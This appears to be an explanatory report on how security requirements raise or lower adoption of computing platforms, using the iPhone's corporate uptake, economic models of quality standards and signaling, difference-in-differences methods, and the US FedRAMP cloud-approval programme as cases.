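# Security requirements and the adoption of new computing platforms: cloud, mobile, open source and AI agents

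## Platforms, security requirements and how adoption is measured

A security requirement is a condition that a law, a regulator or a buyer places on a product before anyone may use it. Businesses and governments placed them on cloud services, smartphones and open-source software as each came into use. In some cases they seem to have opened a market by giving cautious buyers a reason to trust something new, and in others they seem to have kept buyers out.

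*Top 10 reasons IT won't support the iPhone* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2007) reprinted the research firm Forrester's ten reasons for corporate IT departments to refuse Apple's new phone. The two security reasons were that companies could not encrypt the data on the phone and could not remotely lock or wipe a lost one. Three years later, Forrester analyst Jaquith wrote in *iPad And iPhone* that Apple's devices now had enough security options for most businesses to allow them. *Apple Continues To Move Devices Like Crazy* (Bekker, 2011) reported Apple's statement on an earnings call that 91% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, had deployed the iPhone or were testing it by July 2011. This sequence alone does not show whether the security improvements opened the corporate market or whether it would have opened anyway.

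The same question now applies to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision by, for example, running code or sending messages. Some AI companies, investors and safety researchers claim that work to keep agents within their authority, resistant to misuse and harmless to others brings in enough business to pay for itself.

### The terms

A **platform** is a computing base on which others build or run their work. If a hospital's nurses want to look up patient records on smartphones, the phone's operating system is the platform on which the hospital runs its records app. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2020) counts smartphones and tablets as computing platforms, alongside medical devices, industrial control systems and supercomputers, in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. A cloud service is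 also a platform, because customers run their own work on the provider's machines.

**Adoption** is the use of a platform by organisations. Once a hospital's four hundred nurses use phones for their work, the hospital has adopted the phones, and an observer can count this as one organisation or four hundred users.

A hospital's rule that phones must encrypt any patient records they hold is a **security requirement**. According to NIST, such requirements can come from laws, executive orders, regulations, an organisation's own policies and the needs of its work.

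Encryption in a product is a **security feature**, a working protection. A testing laboratory's certificate that the encryption works is **assurance**, evidence that a buyer can look at. NIST's glossary defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a security claim holds or will hold, and its catalogue separates assurance from the features and procedures themselves, which it calls functionality.

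People who say that "security" drove or blocked a technology often confuse rules, certificates and technical protections. The hospital's rule determines which phones nurses may use, whether or not they worry about security. The certificate affects what the hospital believes about a phone, and encryption limits what a thief can read. Any of these can exist without the others. A manufacturer may build in excellent encryption but never pay for a test, so the phone protects records yet fails a rule that requires a certificate. An auditor may pass a product with a serious security hole, and the sale goes through although no patient is safer. If sales jump in the month that a supplier obtains a certificate, the certificate may have satisfied a rule or reassured a nervous buyer, but the jump is not evidence that the product does less harm.

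### Counting adoption

Apple's 91% is the share of firms using the phone, so a company that had given it to its whole sales force counted the same as one with a dozen phones on trial. The figure also depends on which firms are included. On the same call, Apple's finance chief, Peter Oppenheimer, gave a figure of 57% for the Global 500, the largest companies in the world.

Intensity, or how much each adopter uses the platform, can change quite differently from the number of adopters. Oppenheimer named Boston Scientific, Xerox and Salesforce as companies that were deploying iPads by the thousand. In a count of firms, they add no more to the total than three companies with a pilot project, and the total would not change if each of them doubled its order.

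Spending captures some of this, but it mixes price with quantity and often cannot separate business use from private use. Apple sold 20.34 million iPhones in the quarter that Bekker described, but that figure doesn't show how many were used for work. Forrester noted in 2007 that AT&T, the phone's US carrier, would not sell it to business accounts, so an iPhone that an employee used for company e-mail would have appeared in the sales figures as a private purchase.

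Governments often supply another measure, the number of approvals. US federal agencies must use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) when they approve cloud services. An authorisation is an agency's formal decision that it may use a system with its data. *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports that 24 large agencies went from 926 FedRAMP authorisations in July 2019 to 1,478 in April 2023. GAO describes this rise of about 60% as an increase in agencies' use of the authorisations, which does not show that their use of the cloud grew by the same amount.

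The total evidently counts a service once for each agency that approved it, since FedRAMP had only 300 authorised services in April 2023. An agency with ten people using a service adds as much to the total as one with ten thousand. The total also leaves out unauthorised use, and there was a good deal of it. Nine agencies reported that they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation in the last quarter of 2022. In GAO's earlier *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), one agency alone reported 90 unauthorised services.

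The count can also rise without any increase in use. A process that officials drew up in September 2023 requires agencies to start authorisation for any unauthorised service they already use, so each service that is then authorised will add to the count without adding users.

### The missing comparison

Even a perfect measure of adoption would not show whether better security led companies to adopt the iPhone, because much else about the phone also improved between 2007 and 2011. Forrester's other eight objections included the lack of third-party applications, the lack of built-in push e-mail for business, the price and the small number of carriers. By 2011 the objection about applications no longer applied either. When Oppenheimer explained the phone's spread through large companies, he credited "strong employee demand" and the chance to develop custom apps, and did not mention security.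 He may have been wrong, or may have chosen reasons that would please investors, but we cannot tell from the sales record. Every company was offered the same phone at the same time, so there are no sales of an iPhone with apps but without encryption to compare.

As a technology matures, it becomes cheaper, more capable, better understood and usually more secure over the same few years, and more organisations adopt it. Security and adoption would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. Adoption can also lead to better security. Forrester predicted in 2007 that senior executives would buy iPhones for themselves and then expect their IT departments to support them. A manufacturer that gains large customers this way has good reason to build what their security staff ask for.

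The same problem is worse for federal cloud computing. The White House budget office began requiring agencies to move to the cloud where feasible in 2010, and set up FedRAMP in 2011. Growth after that could have come from the order to move, the approval scheme, falling prices or all of them. The 24 agencies held 390 authorisations in June 2017, and the total nearly quadrupled in six years. That growth is consistent with FedRAMP having sped up the move to the cloud, but also with it having slowed a move that would otherwise have gone much faster.

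### Difference-in-differences

What is missing is an estimate of how adoption would have gone without the requirement. The commonest way to get one is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that a rule affected with the change in a similar group that it did not. Suppose one state requires cloud providers to pass a security audit and its neighbour does not, and suppose researchers know the share of firms that use the cloud in each (the figures here are invented):

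| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 20% | 35% | +15 points |
| State without the rule | 25% | 34% | +9 points |
| Difference between the changes | | | **+6 points** |

The neighbour gained 9 points with no rule. If the first state would also have gained 9 points without the rule, the rule accounts for 6 points, not the 15 we would estimate from the first state alone. If the neighbour had instead gone from 25% to 45%, a gain of 20 points, the same assumption would give an estimated effect of minus 5 points. The rule would then have slowed adoption in the first state, even though adoption there still rose by 15 points.

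Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025) point out in *Difference-in-Differences Designs* that the basic method needs "just four means". It also needs an assumption called parallel trends, which is that without the rule, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if the groups started at different levels, as the two states do. Baker and colleagues call this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because no one can observe how the group subject to the rule would have changed without it.

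Baker and colleagues give an example using real data on whether deaths among working-age adults fell in states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, in 2014. When they weighted every county equally, deaths per 100,000 adults rose by 9.3 in the expanding states and 9.1 in the others, an effect of 0.1 (the figures are rounded). When they weighted counties by population, the rises were 3.7 and 6.3, an effect of -2.6. Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standard, and they offer the results for teaching only. Still, anyone studying a security requirement faces the same choice. Researchers who weight firms equally estimate the effect on the average firm, while those who weight firms by size estimate the effect on the average worker. If a rule shut out many small firms while a few large ones expanded, the first estimate could easily be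 negative and the second positive.

Parallel trends can fail in ways that are particularly relevant to computing platforms. A legislature may pass a security law because digital business in its state is already growing fast, so the estimate includes growth that would have happened anyway. Firms that know a rule is coming may delay buying until certified products exist, which lowers adoption before the rule and makes its effect look larger. Baker and colleagues also list the condition that a rule in one place must not affect outcomes in another, which is probably the hardest to meet here. A cloud provider that strengthens its service to satisfy one state will usually sell the same service in the next. If the improvement attracts customers in both, adoption also rises in the comparison group, which biases the estimate of a real effect towards zero.

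Researchers cannot prove the assumption, but they can gather evidence for or against it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the recent methods literature, recommends an event-study plot, which in the simplest case shows the gap between the two groups in each period before and after the rule. If the gap was already widening before the rule, the result is suspect. A steady gap is reassuring only if the data are precise enough to detect a drift, so the survey also recommends checking that precision and calculating how far the trends could diverge before the conclusion would change.

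States often adopt similar laws at different times, and economists long estimated the effects with a single regression over all states and years. That regression in effect uses states that already have the law as part of the comparison for states that pass it later. If the effect in the early states is still growing, the regression subtracts that growth and can produce a negative estimate even when every true effect is positive. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The sign changed in 14.9% of comparisons with one newer method and 12.0% with another, and part of that was statistical noise. Hull put the chance that the older regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign at 2.4% or less. A study from 2012 therefore need not be rejected for its regression alone. The newer methods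 also assume parallel trends, so using one would not show whether the study's two groups were comparable.

### Ranking the evidence

The strongest evidence on whether a requirement caused a change in adoption comes from causal studies, which use difference-in-differences or another explicit comparison. Only these studies directly address what would have happened without the requirement. They are also scarce and narrow, and a result for hospitals under one state's law may not apply to banks.

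Administrative counts, such as the FedRAMP totals, come next. They are based on records rather than memory or opinion, and they can show that something grew, by how much and when. But they have no built-in comparison group, and their value depends on how closely they track what matters.

Surveys of buyers are weaker evidence than registers, but they record people's reasons, which registers do not. The reason a buyer gives may not be the real one, however. Elmer-DeWitt remarked that the IT managers in Forrester's audience "don't need many excuses" to turn away another platform. Security gives them a respectable excuse. Respondents also interpret the same question differently. When GAO asked cloud providers what a FedRAMP authorisation had cost them, four of the eight that gave figures left out their own labour and contractors.

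Company histories rank last as evidence because the people who write them are usually selling something and because failed companies seldom write one. They are still worth reading for the sequence and details that do not appear in a statistical study of whole states. For example, a history can show that a customer signed only after a particular feature shipped, or that thousands of employees were using a product before its maker could offer any account of its security.

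## How a security requirement can raise or lower adoption

A firm will usually adopt a platform if it expects the benefits to exceed the cost. Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, a review of research on how technologies spread, treat the spread of any technology as the sum of many such decisions, most of which firms make with limited information. The cost of a computing platform includes its price and the losses the firm expects from security failures, such as stolen records, fines or days without service. A security requirement can change the price, the expected losses, what the platform can do and who may legally buy it. Some of these changes attract buyers and others deter them, and a single requirement can cause both kinds.

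### Smaller losses, and who bears them

Suppose a hospital expects stolen phones to cost it $50,000 a year. A security requirement leads the manufacturer to add remote wipe, which cuts the expected cost to $10,000. The phones are now worth $40,000 a year more to the hospital, so it gains as long as it pays less than $40,000 a year extra for them.

A security requirement can raise adoption only if the buyer bears the loss it prevents. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer users might happily spend $100 on software that protects them from attack, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using their machines against Amazon or Microsoft. A requirement aimed at that second kind of harm raises the buyer's costs without benefiting the buyer, so we should expect it to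 lower adoption even if everyone else is better off.

Law and contract often determine who bears a loss. Anderson compares how countries dealt with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. US banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, which Anderson attributes to liability giving them a reason to spend the money well. The comparison covers only a few countries, and other differences between their banks might explain the result, but the mechanism is plausible.

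A requirement that moves liability from the buyer to the supplier lowers the buyer's expected loss even before the supplier improves its security. The supplier will raise its price to cover the risk, so adoption should rise only if the supplier can prevent or absorb the losses more cheaply than its customers can. A cloud provider can probably prevent a break-in more cheaply than a dental practice can. Absorbing the losses is harder for the provider, because one flaw may expose thousands of its customers at once.

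### Quality that buyers cannot see

Most buyers cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one, and this can shrink a market even if secure products are available at prices buyers would pay. Anderson illustrates this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. Buyers have an even chance of getting a good car, so they offer $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars are sold, and the price drops to $1,000.

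The idea comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which shows that trade can stop altogether when buyers can't tell good products from bad. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is evenly spread between 0 and 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at any price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody buys a car at any price. Anderson argues that the same mechanism explains why bad security products tend to drive out good ones, even in fairly competitive markets.

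One remedy is a minimum quality standard, which keeps the worst products off the market. If a regulator bans cars below quality *m* in Akerlof's model, the average car on offer at price *p* has quality (*m* + *p*)/2, and buyers will pay up to 0.75(*m* + *p*) for it. That covers the price as long as *p* is no more than 3*m*, so some trade becomes possible. If buyers have enough money for every car, the market then looks like this:

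| Minimum quality | Quality of the cars that sell | Share of all cars that sell |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 | 33% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 to 2 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 25% |

Raising the minimum standard enlarges the market until the minimum reaches about 0.67, because buyers become confident enough to pay a price at which owners of better cars will sell. Above that, every permitted car already sells, so raising the minimum further only removes cars that people were buying.

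In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, Hayne Leland (1979) concluded that minimum standards in markets of this type raise welfare in some cases, though they are not generally the best possible solution. According to a summary of the model on the blog Healthcare Economist, a standard helps most when buyers care a great deal about quality, demand responds little to price and quality is cheap to provide. Hospitals buying cloud storage may well meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that security is cheap to provide.

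Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. A high standard keeps out competitors, so an established supplier's support for a strict security rule is poor evidence that the rule will enlarge the market. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that a minimum standard may or may not be desirable, but found that Leland's stronger conclusion, that licensing is always desirable, fails if suppliers' opportunity costs fall instead of rising. Carl Shapiro modelled markets in which sellers earn a premium for a good reputation and found that even the best standard generally excludes some items that consumers would like to buy.

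The effect also depends on how suppliers compete. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, studied firms that compete on price and pay higher fixed costs for higher quality. A standard forces the low-quality firms to improve, and the high-quality firms then improve too, to stay ahead. The quality gap still narrows, so firms compete harder on price, prices fall relative to quality, and more consumers buy. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, changed one assumption, so that firms compete on how much they produce, and found that a mildly restrictive standard always lowers total welfare. A cloud provider chooses both its capacity and its prices, so it is unclear from theory alone which result applies.

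### Certificates as signals

A market can let good suppliers signal their quality instead of banning bad products. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that a signal separates good sellers from bad ones only if it costs the good sellers less to send.

In Spence's example, an employer cannot tell apart two groups of workers, whose work is worth 1 and 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y* units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers will choose not to qualify if 2 − *y* < 1, which means *y* > 1. The more productive workers will qualify if 2 − *y*/2 > 1, which means *y* < 2. Any *y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, although education in this example makes nobody more productive.

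A security certificate can work the same way. A supplier that already controls access and keeps good logs can pass an audit cheaply, while a careless one has to rebuild its systems first. Unlike education in Spence's example, an audit may also improve the product, but buyers can benefit even if it doesn't.

Sorting can still cost more than it is worth. At *y* = 1.8, a productive worker earns 2, spends 0.9 on education and keeps 1.1, while a less productive worker earns 1. If half the workers are productive and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5, so signalling at that level leaves both groups worse off. A stricter audit can likewise raise costs without giving buyers any more information than an easier one would.

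The signal also weakens if careless suppliers can find a lenient auditor, and a weak certificate can even attract the worst sellers. Anderson describes suppliers finding lenient auditors under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of products. The US government had carried out evaluations itself under an earlier scheme, the Orange Book, and relied on the results. Under the Common Criteria, the supplier pays a commercial laboratory and can look for the one that asks the fewest questions. Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed cases, and the scheme did not work satisfactorily in any of them.

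Buyers can also judge quality by a supplier's brand. Akerlof notes that a brand name lets customers retaliate against a disappointing supplier by no longer buying from it. Anderson adds that managers often choose a big-name supplier's product, even when they know it is inferior, because they are then less likely to lose their jobs if something goes wrong. A certificate should therefore help an unknown supplier more than a famous one.

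### Permission to buy, and assessments that buyers share

Some customers cannot buy a product until it meets a security requirement. A government agency that needs an authorisation, for example, cannot buy a product without one, even at a discount. Once the product is authorised, the agency can buy it immediately.

A route to authorisation makes adoption possible where agencies would otherwise face a ban, but hinders it where they could otherwise buy whatever they liked. Supporters and critics of an approval scheme can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about its effect because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

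A common requirement can also replace many separate ones. If ten large customers each insist on their own $1 million assessment, the supplier and its customers together spend $10 million. If all ten accept the same assessment, they spend $1 million. But if each customer distrusts the others' work or adds its own conditions, the common assessment becomes an eleventh assessment instead of replacing the other ten.

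### Price, delay and lost functions

Suppliers spend money on audits, staff and redesign to meet a security requirement, and they pass at least part of the cost on to buyers. Buyers who expected few losses then pay more for protection they hardly value.

Delay can reduce adoption as much as a higher price can. Hall and Khan point out that a firm chooses between adopting now and adopting later. It cannot recover most of the cost of training staff and changing its systems, so under uncertainty it does better to wait until the benefits are somewhat above the costs. A rule that regulators have announced but not finished gives firms another reason to wait, because a platform they buy now may later fail the rule. A finished rule removes that uncertainty and could speed up adoption, even if its terms are strict. Assessment also takes time, and the supplier may have a newer, unassessed version by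 the time it is finished.

Security measures can also remove functions that people want. A phone that blocks unapproved apps, for example, is safer but less useful. This tradeoff matters especially for platforms, because their value depends on what others build on them. It is central to Anderson's explanation of why so many platforms were insecure.

Anderson's argument starts from three features of information technology markets. A product is worth more to each user if many others use it. Developing it costs a great deal, while extra copies cost almost nothing. And customers who have chosen a product find it expensive to switch. Together, these tend to produce a few dominant firms, so suppliers race to win customers early. Security work before launch delays them. It also makes work harder for the outside developers whose applications attract users, so in Anderson's words "mandatory security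 would subtract value". He concludes that "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is a perfectly rational attitude in many such markets.

Microsoft's Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support, and Windows NT had access controls that application developers could easily bypass. Forrester objected to the iPhone in 2007 and approved it in 2010, which also fits the argument but fits several other explanations too. Anderson warns that security features added later may be meant to lock customers in. He reports that some printers used cryptography to check for the maker's own toner and quietly dropped from 1,200 to 300 dots per inch if they found a competitor's.

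If Anderson is right, a security requirement reduces a new platform's adoption most when it doesn't apply to the platform's rivals, because the platform then loses to them. If all the rival platforms must meet the requirement before launch, none falls behind the others, but customers may stay longer with the older technology these platforms are meant to replace.

A requirement can also reduce the number of suppliers, because some will find compliance too expensive. Hall and Khan review research on mobile phones which found that European consumers adopted them more slowly where fewer firms dominated the market. In the United States between 1984 and 1988, prices were lower in markets with two operators than in those with one. This research did not concern security rules, but a rule that leaves a market with fewer suppliers could similarly slow adoption or raise prices.

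### A worked example

A small model with invented figures shows how these forces combine. All amounts are in thousands of dollars a year. A thousand firms are considering a platform priced at 40. Their valuations of it, before security losses, are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Six hundred are ordinary firms that expect security losses of 30. The other 400 are in regulated industries and expect losses of 80, because a breach would also bring fines and investigations.

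A firm adopts the platform if the platform is worth more to it than the price plus the expected loss. For an ordinary firm, that means a value above 70. Three in ten ordinary firms value it that highly, so 180 adopt. A regulated firm would have to value it above 120, and none does, so total adoption is 180.

Now a requirement obliges the supplier to provide an assurance. It cuts expected losses to 10 for ordinary firms and 20 for regulated ones, and adds an amount *c* to the price. An ordinary firm now adopts if its value is above 50 + *c*, and a regulated firm if its value is above 60 + *c*. For *c* up to 40, the numbers of adopters are:

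- ordinary firms: 600 × (50 − *c*)/100 = 300 − 6*c*
- regulated firms: 400 × (40 − *c*)/100 = 160 − 4*c*
- all firms: 460 − 10*c*

| Added price *c* | Ordinary firms | Regulated firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| 8 | 252 | 128 | 380 |
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 24 | 156 | 64 | 220 |
| 28 | 132 | 48 | 180 |

At *c* = 8, the assurance more than doubles adoption, and both groups gain. Ordinary firms save 20 in expected losses, so once *c* passes 20 the assurance costs them more than it is worth, and some drop out. Regulated firms save 60 and continue to join. At *c* = 24, the platform has 40 more customers in total than before, but 24 fewer ordinary ones. At *c* = 28, the total is the same as before, with 48 regulated firms replacing 48 ordinary ones.

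A requirement can thus expand a market overall while shrinking part of it. At *c* = 24, the requirement raises adoption by 22% among all firms but reduces it by 13% among ordinary firms, so a study of all firms and a study of only ordinary firms would correctly find opposite effects.

A security requirement can also raise adoption while reducing firms' total benefit. Before the requirement, the 180 adopters gain an average of $15,000 each, or $2.7 million in all. With the requirement at *c* = 24, the 156 ordinary adopters gain an average of $13,000 and the 64 regulated adopters an average of $8,000, for a total of $2.54 million. There are 40 more adopters, but the total benefit is $160,000 lower.

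Much of the harm comes from making the assurance compulsory. If the supplier could sell the platform with or without it, then at *c* = 24 the original 180 ordinary firms would buy the plain version and the 64 regulated firms would buy the assured one, for a total of 244. This works only if buyers can tell the two versions apart, and Akerlof's problem arises because they often cannot.

### When the cost is fixed

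The model treats *c* as given, but much of the cost of compliance is fixed regardless of how many customers a supplier has. A $1 million assessment costs $100,000 per customer for a supplier with ten customers and $1,000 per customer for one with a thousand. In the market above, where no firm values the platform at more than $100,000, the supplier with ten customers could not pass its cost on to any of them.

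Suppose each supplier must pay for this assessment every year and recover the cost through *c*. A single supplier serving the whole market could charge about 2.3 and would have 437 customers. Five suppliers with equal shares would each have to charge about 17.6, and total adoption would fall to 284. Six could not all recover the cost, because customers would together pay at most $5.29 million for the assurance, at *c* = 23. The requirement therefore favours large suppliers, and the market is cheapest to serve with only one, although that supplier would have no rival to stop it from raising the price.

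*Quality Regulation and Competition* (Atal, Cuesta and Sæthre, 2022) studies another market in which buyers cannot judge quality. Chile began requiring makers of generic drugs to prove that their products work in the body the same way as the original drug. The paper compares drugs that came under the rule at different times and finds that the rule cut the number of products by 21% and raised the average price paid by 13%, although the head of the country's drug agency had "no doubts that drug prices will decrease". In small markets, where makers had fewer sales to cover the cost of certification, the number of products fell by 30% and prices rose by 26%.

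Yet the rule also made patients value cheap, unbranded generics substantially more, according to a model that Atal and colleagues fitted to the data. Better information about quality accounted for 87% of that change. Patients' valuation of branded generics did not change, as we would expect if brands already signal quality. Estimated welfare rose by $35 million to $63 million a year overall, despite the higher prices. In the model, subsidies for certification would have reversed much of the harm to competition, particularly in small markets. These welfare estimates depend more on the model's assumptions than the findings on products and prices do. Drugs also differ from platforms, which become more valuable as more people use them.

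### What each channel predicts

Several of these channels would change total adoption in the same way, so we cannot tell from the total alone which of them is operating. The channels differ in which buyers respond, when they respond and what else changes.

| Channel | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Lower expected losses | Adoption rises after a working protection ships, most of all among buyers with the most to lose, and incidents per user fall |
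| Quality made visible | Adoption rises after a certificate, even if the product has not changed, and little-known suppliers gain most |
| Legal permission | Adoption jumps at the date of authorisation, but only among buyers that the rule covers |
| Shared assessment | Later buyers approve the product faster and more cheaply than the first one did |
| Liability moved to the supplier | Adoption rises after a change in contracts or law, and suppliers put more effort into prevention |
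| Higher price | Buyers with small expected losses leave or never join |
| Delay | Adoption dips while a rule is pending or applications are waiting, then recovers |
| Lost functions | Customers use the platform less, developers go elsewhere and unapproved use grows |
| Fewer suppliers | Small suppliers leave, and prices rise most in small markets |
| Ship first, secure later | Successful platforms start with weak security and improve it after they have many users |

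When a product's sales rise after it is certified, the certificate may have given buyers legal permission to purchase it or reassured them about its quality. Sales to buyers the rule doesn't cover help to distinguish these effects. If private companies start buying a service when a government agency authorises it for its own use, the authorisation has probably reassured them, since they never needed the permission. If only agencies buy it, the authorisation may only have satisfied the rule.

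## US government cloud approval: FedRAMP

FedRAMP uses two of these channels. It gives US agencies legal permission to use a cloud service, and it lets them share one security assessment instead of each doing its own. Before creating it, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had already pushed agencies towards the cloud. OMB's plan of December 2010, whose cloud policy became known as Cloud First, required agencies to move their computing to the cloud where feasible. A strategy issued two months later required them to evaluate cloud options before making any new investment. OMB created FedRAMP in December 2011, restricting which clouds agencies could use. The programme began operating in June 2012, and agencies had two years from then to bring the services they already used under it. OMB exempted private clouds that serve a single organisation from inside federal facilities.

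### The approval process

The two GAO reviews describe the process that suppliers have followed for most of FedRAMP's history. It starts by rating the harm that could result if a service's data leaked, changed or became unavailable. The harm would be limited for a low-impact service, serious for a moderate-impact service, and severe or catastrophic for a high-impact service, such as a police or health system. Each level has a baseline, which lists the controls, or safeguards, that a service must have. The moderate and high baselines both include multifactor authentication, for example. In April 2023, 76% of the authorisations held by the 24 large agencies were for moderate-impact services and 17% for high-impact ones.

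The supplier writes a plan explaining how it implements each control, then hires an outside assessor. The assessor tests the controls and reports the results, and the supplier lists the remaining weaknesses and how it will fix them. In the survey for GAO's 2019 review, 22 of 23 agencies considered these outside assessments beneficial, including 10 that considered them very beneficial.

The supplier pays the assessor, however, and Anderson blamed the same arrangement for sending suppliers to lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. Two suppliers told GAO for its 2024 review that assessors interpreted FedRAMP's requirements inconsistently. Another said it was difficult to find an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. Suppliers evidently had a choice and assessors differed, but this does not prove that any supplier sought a lenient one.

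The supplier also needed a government body to take on the review. For years it could apply to the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP. The board selected services partly by how much agencies already used them. Other suppliers had to find a sponsor, an agency willing to lead the review. The sponsor examines the plan, the test report and the list of weaknesses, then signs a letter authorising its own use of the service. FedRAMP's programme office checks the documents and lists the service as FedRAMP-authorised only after the sponsor has signed.

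A second agency can then reuse the documents instead of repeating the tests. It still makes its own decision, because the official who signs accepts the risk on that agency's behalf.

Continuous monitoring begins after approval. Assessors retest a core set of controls at least once a year, and agencies are supposed to follow the results, but some have been slow to do so. In June 2026, GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

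### One assessment, many agencies

GSA describes FedRAMP's approach as "do once, use many times". VA estimated that sponsoring a service cost it about $380,000. If five agencies each did the same work for one service, they would spend $1.9 million. If one agency sponsored it and the other four spent, say, $40,000 each on reading the results, the total would be $540,000. The saving depends heavily on the $40,000 figure, which is invented because GAO's estimates cover sponsoring a service, not reusing another agency's approval.

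Agencies reuse approvals. In April 2023 the 24 large agencies held an average of about five authorisations for each service that FedRAMP had approved, though a few popular services may account for many of these. In the 2019 survey, 21 of 23 agencies said that relying on the joint board's authorisations reduced the cost of reviewing services. The agencies were giving opinions rather than measured savings, but they had direct experience of both kinds of review.

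Officials also said that reuse was harder because agencies could read a supplier's documents for 30 days at a time, which one official considered too short, and because nondisclosure agreements restricted what reviewers could share. They said the documents varied in quality, so some agencies had to do additional work on services that FedRAMP had already approved. They considered the joint board's reviews slower but more detailed than agency-led reviews.

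Sharing also gives each agency a reason to wait for another to sponsor, because the sponsor pays for the full review and every later agency benefits. Four suppliers, two of them small businesses, told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Agencies wanted their services but not the cost of leading the review. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, complained in 2024 that several agencies sponsored none of the cloud services they used.

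Among the five agencies that gave GAO cost estimates for 2020 to 2022, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and VA sponsored 64 of 82 services. A supplier without a customer among the agencies that regularly sponsored services therefore had a harder time getting FedRAMP approval, however secure its product was.

### What the growth in authorisations can show

Growth in the number of authorisations held by the 24 large agencies slowed after 2019:

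| Date | Authorisations | Increase since previous count | Average added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | – | – |
| July 2019 | 926 | 137% | about 250 |
| April 2023 | 1,478 | 60% | about 150 |

Part of the growth may reflect more complete reporting. FedRAMP's office compiled the figures up to 2019 from letters that agencies sent it voluntarily. When GAO examined ten agency systems that relied on approved cloud services, agencies had sent in the cloud authorisation letter for only three. Ten systems are too few to estimate how many letters were missing overall. But if agencies became more diligent about sending them, the count would have risen without any new use of the cloud.

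The count also gives an authorisation for one finished application the same weight as one for the servers and storage on which an agency runs hundreds of its own programs. In 2023, 65% of the authorisations were for services that supplied only finished software, and less than 4% were for basic infrastructure alone. Six agencies had at least 100 authorisations each, while 13 had fewer than 50. These figures do not include dollar amounts, so the number of small applications could grow quickly while cloud spending grows slowly, or the reverse.

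The count also does not separate FedRAMP's effect from that of Cloud First. The FedRAMP rule covered all executive agencies from the same date, so there is no exempt group to compare them with. There is also no obvious foreign government that ordered a similar move to the cloud without such a programme.

FedRAMP's effect also depends on what would have existed in its place. Federal law already made each agency responsible for the security of its systems, including those that contractors ran, and OMB required an official to authorise each system before use. Without FedRAMP, agencies would probably have kept assessing cloud services one at a time, and its defenders usually compare it with this practice. Industry critics usually compare it with a rule that lets agencies accept the evidence that a bank or an insurer accepts, which would avoid the second assessment that FedRAMP adds.

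### What approval costs

GAO asked agencies and suppliers what they had spent, and their estimates ran from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. The agencies' estimates for sponsoring one service were:

| Agency | Services sponsored, 2020–22 | Services with a cost estimate | Estimated cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 27 | 27 | $380,000 on average |
| Health and Human Services | 37 | 18 | $69,000 on average for 16, $16,000 for two |
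| Treasury | 9 | 5 | $205,000 to $706,000 |
| Homeland Security | 7 | 7 | $12,000 to $378,000 |
| Small Business Administration | 2 | 2 | $18,000 on average |

VA's figure is 21 times the Small Business Administration's for nominally the same task. Much of the gap may come from how agencies calculated their costs. VA, HHS and the Small Business Administration multiplied average hours by an average wage, while Treasury used project budgets. Homeland Security, unlike others, included the annual assessments that follow approval. The Department of Labor did not track its costs.

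Eight suppliers reported costs totaling about $12.4 million. The average was $1.55 million, and the range was $300,000 to $3.7 million. One supplier's figure of $367,000 covered only the outside assessor, while a small business that also counted staff, contractors and infrastructure changes reported $3 million. The true cost to suppliers is therefore probably nearer the top of the range than the bottom. GAO concluded that OMB did not know the actual cost of sponsorship because it had asked agencies only for their total spending on cloud security.

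Most of this is a fixed cost of compliance, which favours large suppliers. If the small business that spent $3 million sold to five agencies, the average for an authorised service, it would have to recover $600,000 from each. But GAO's sample of 13 suppliers, three of them small businesses, cannot show how many small firms gave up because of the cost.

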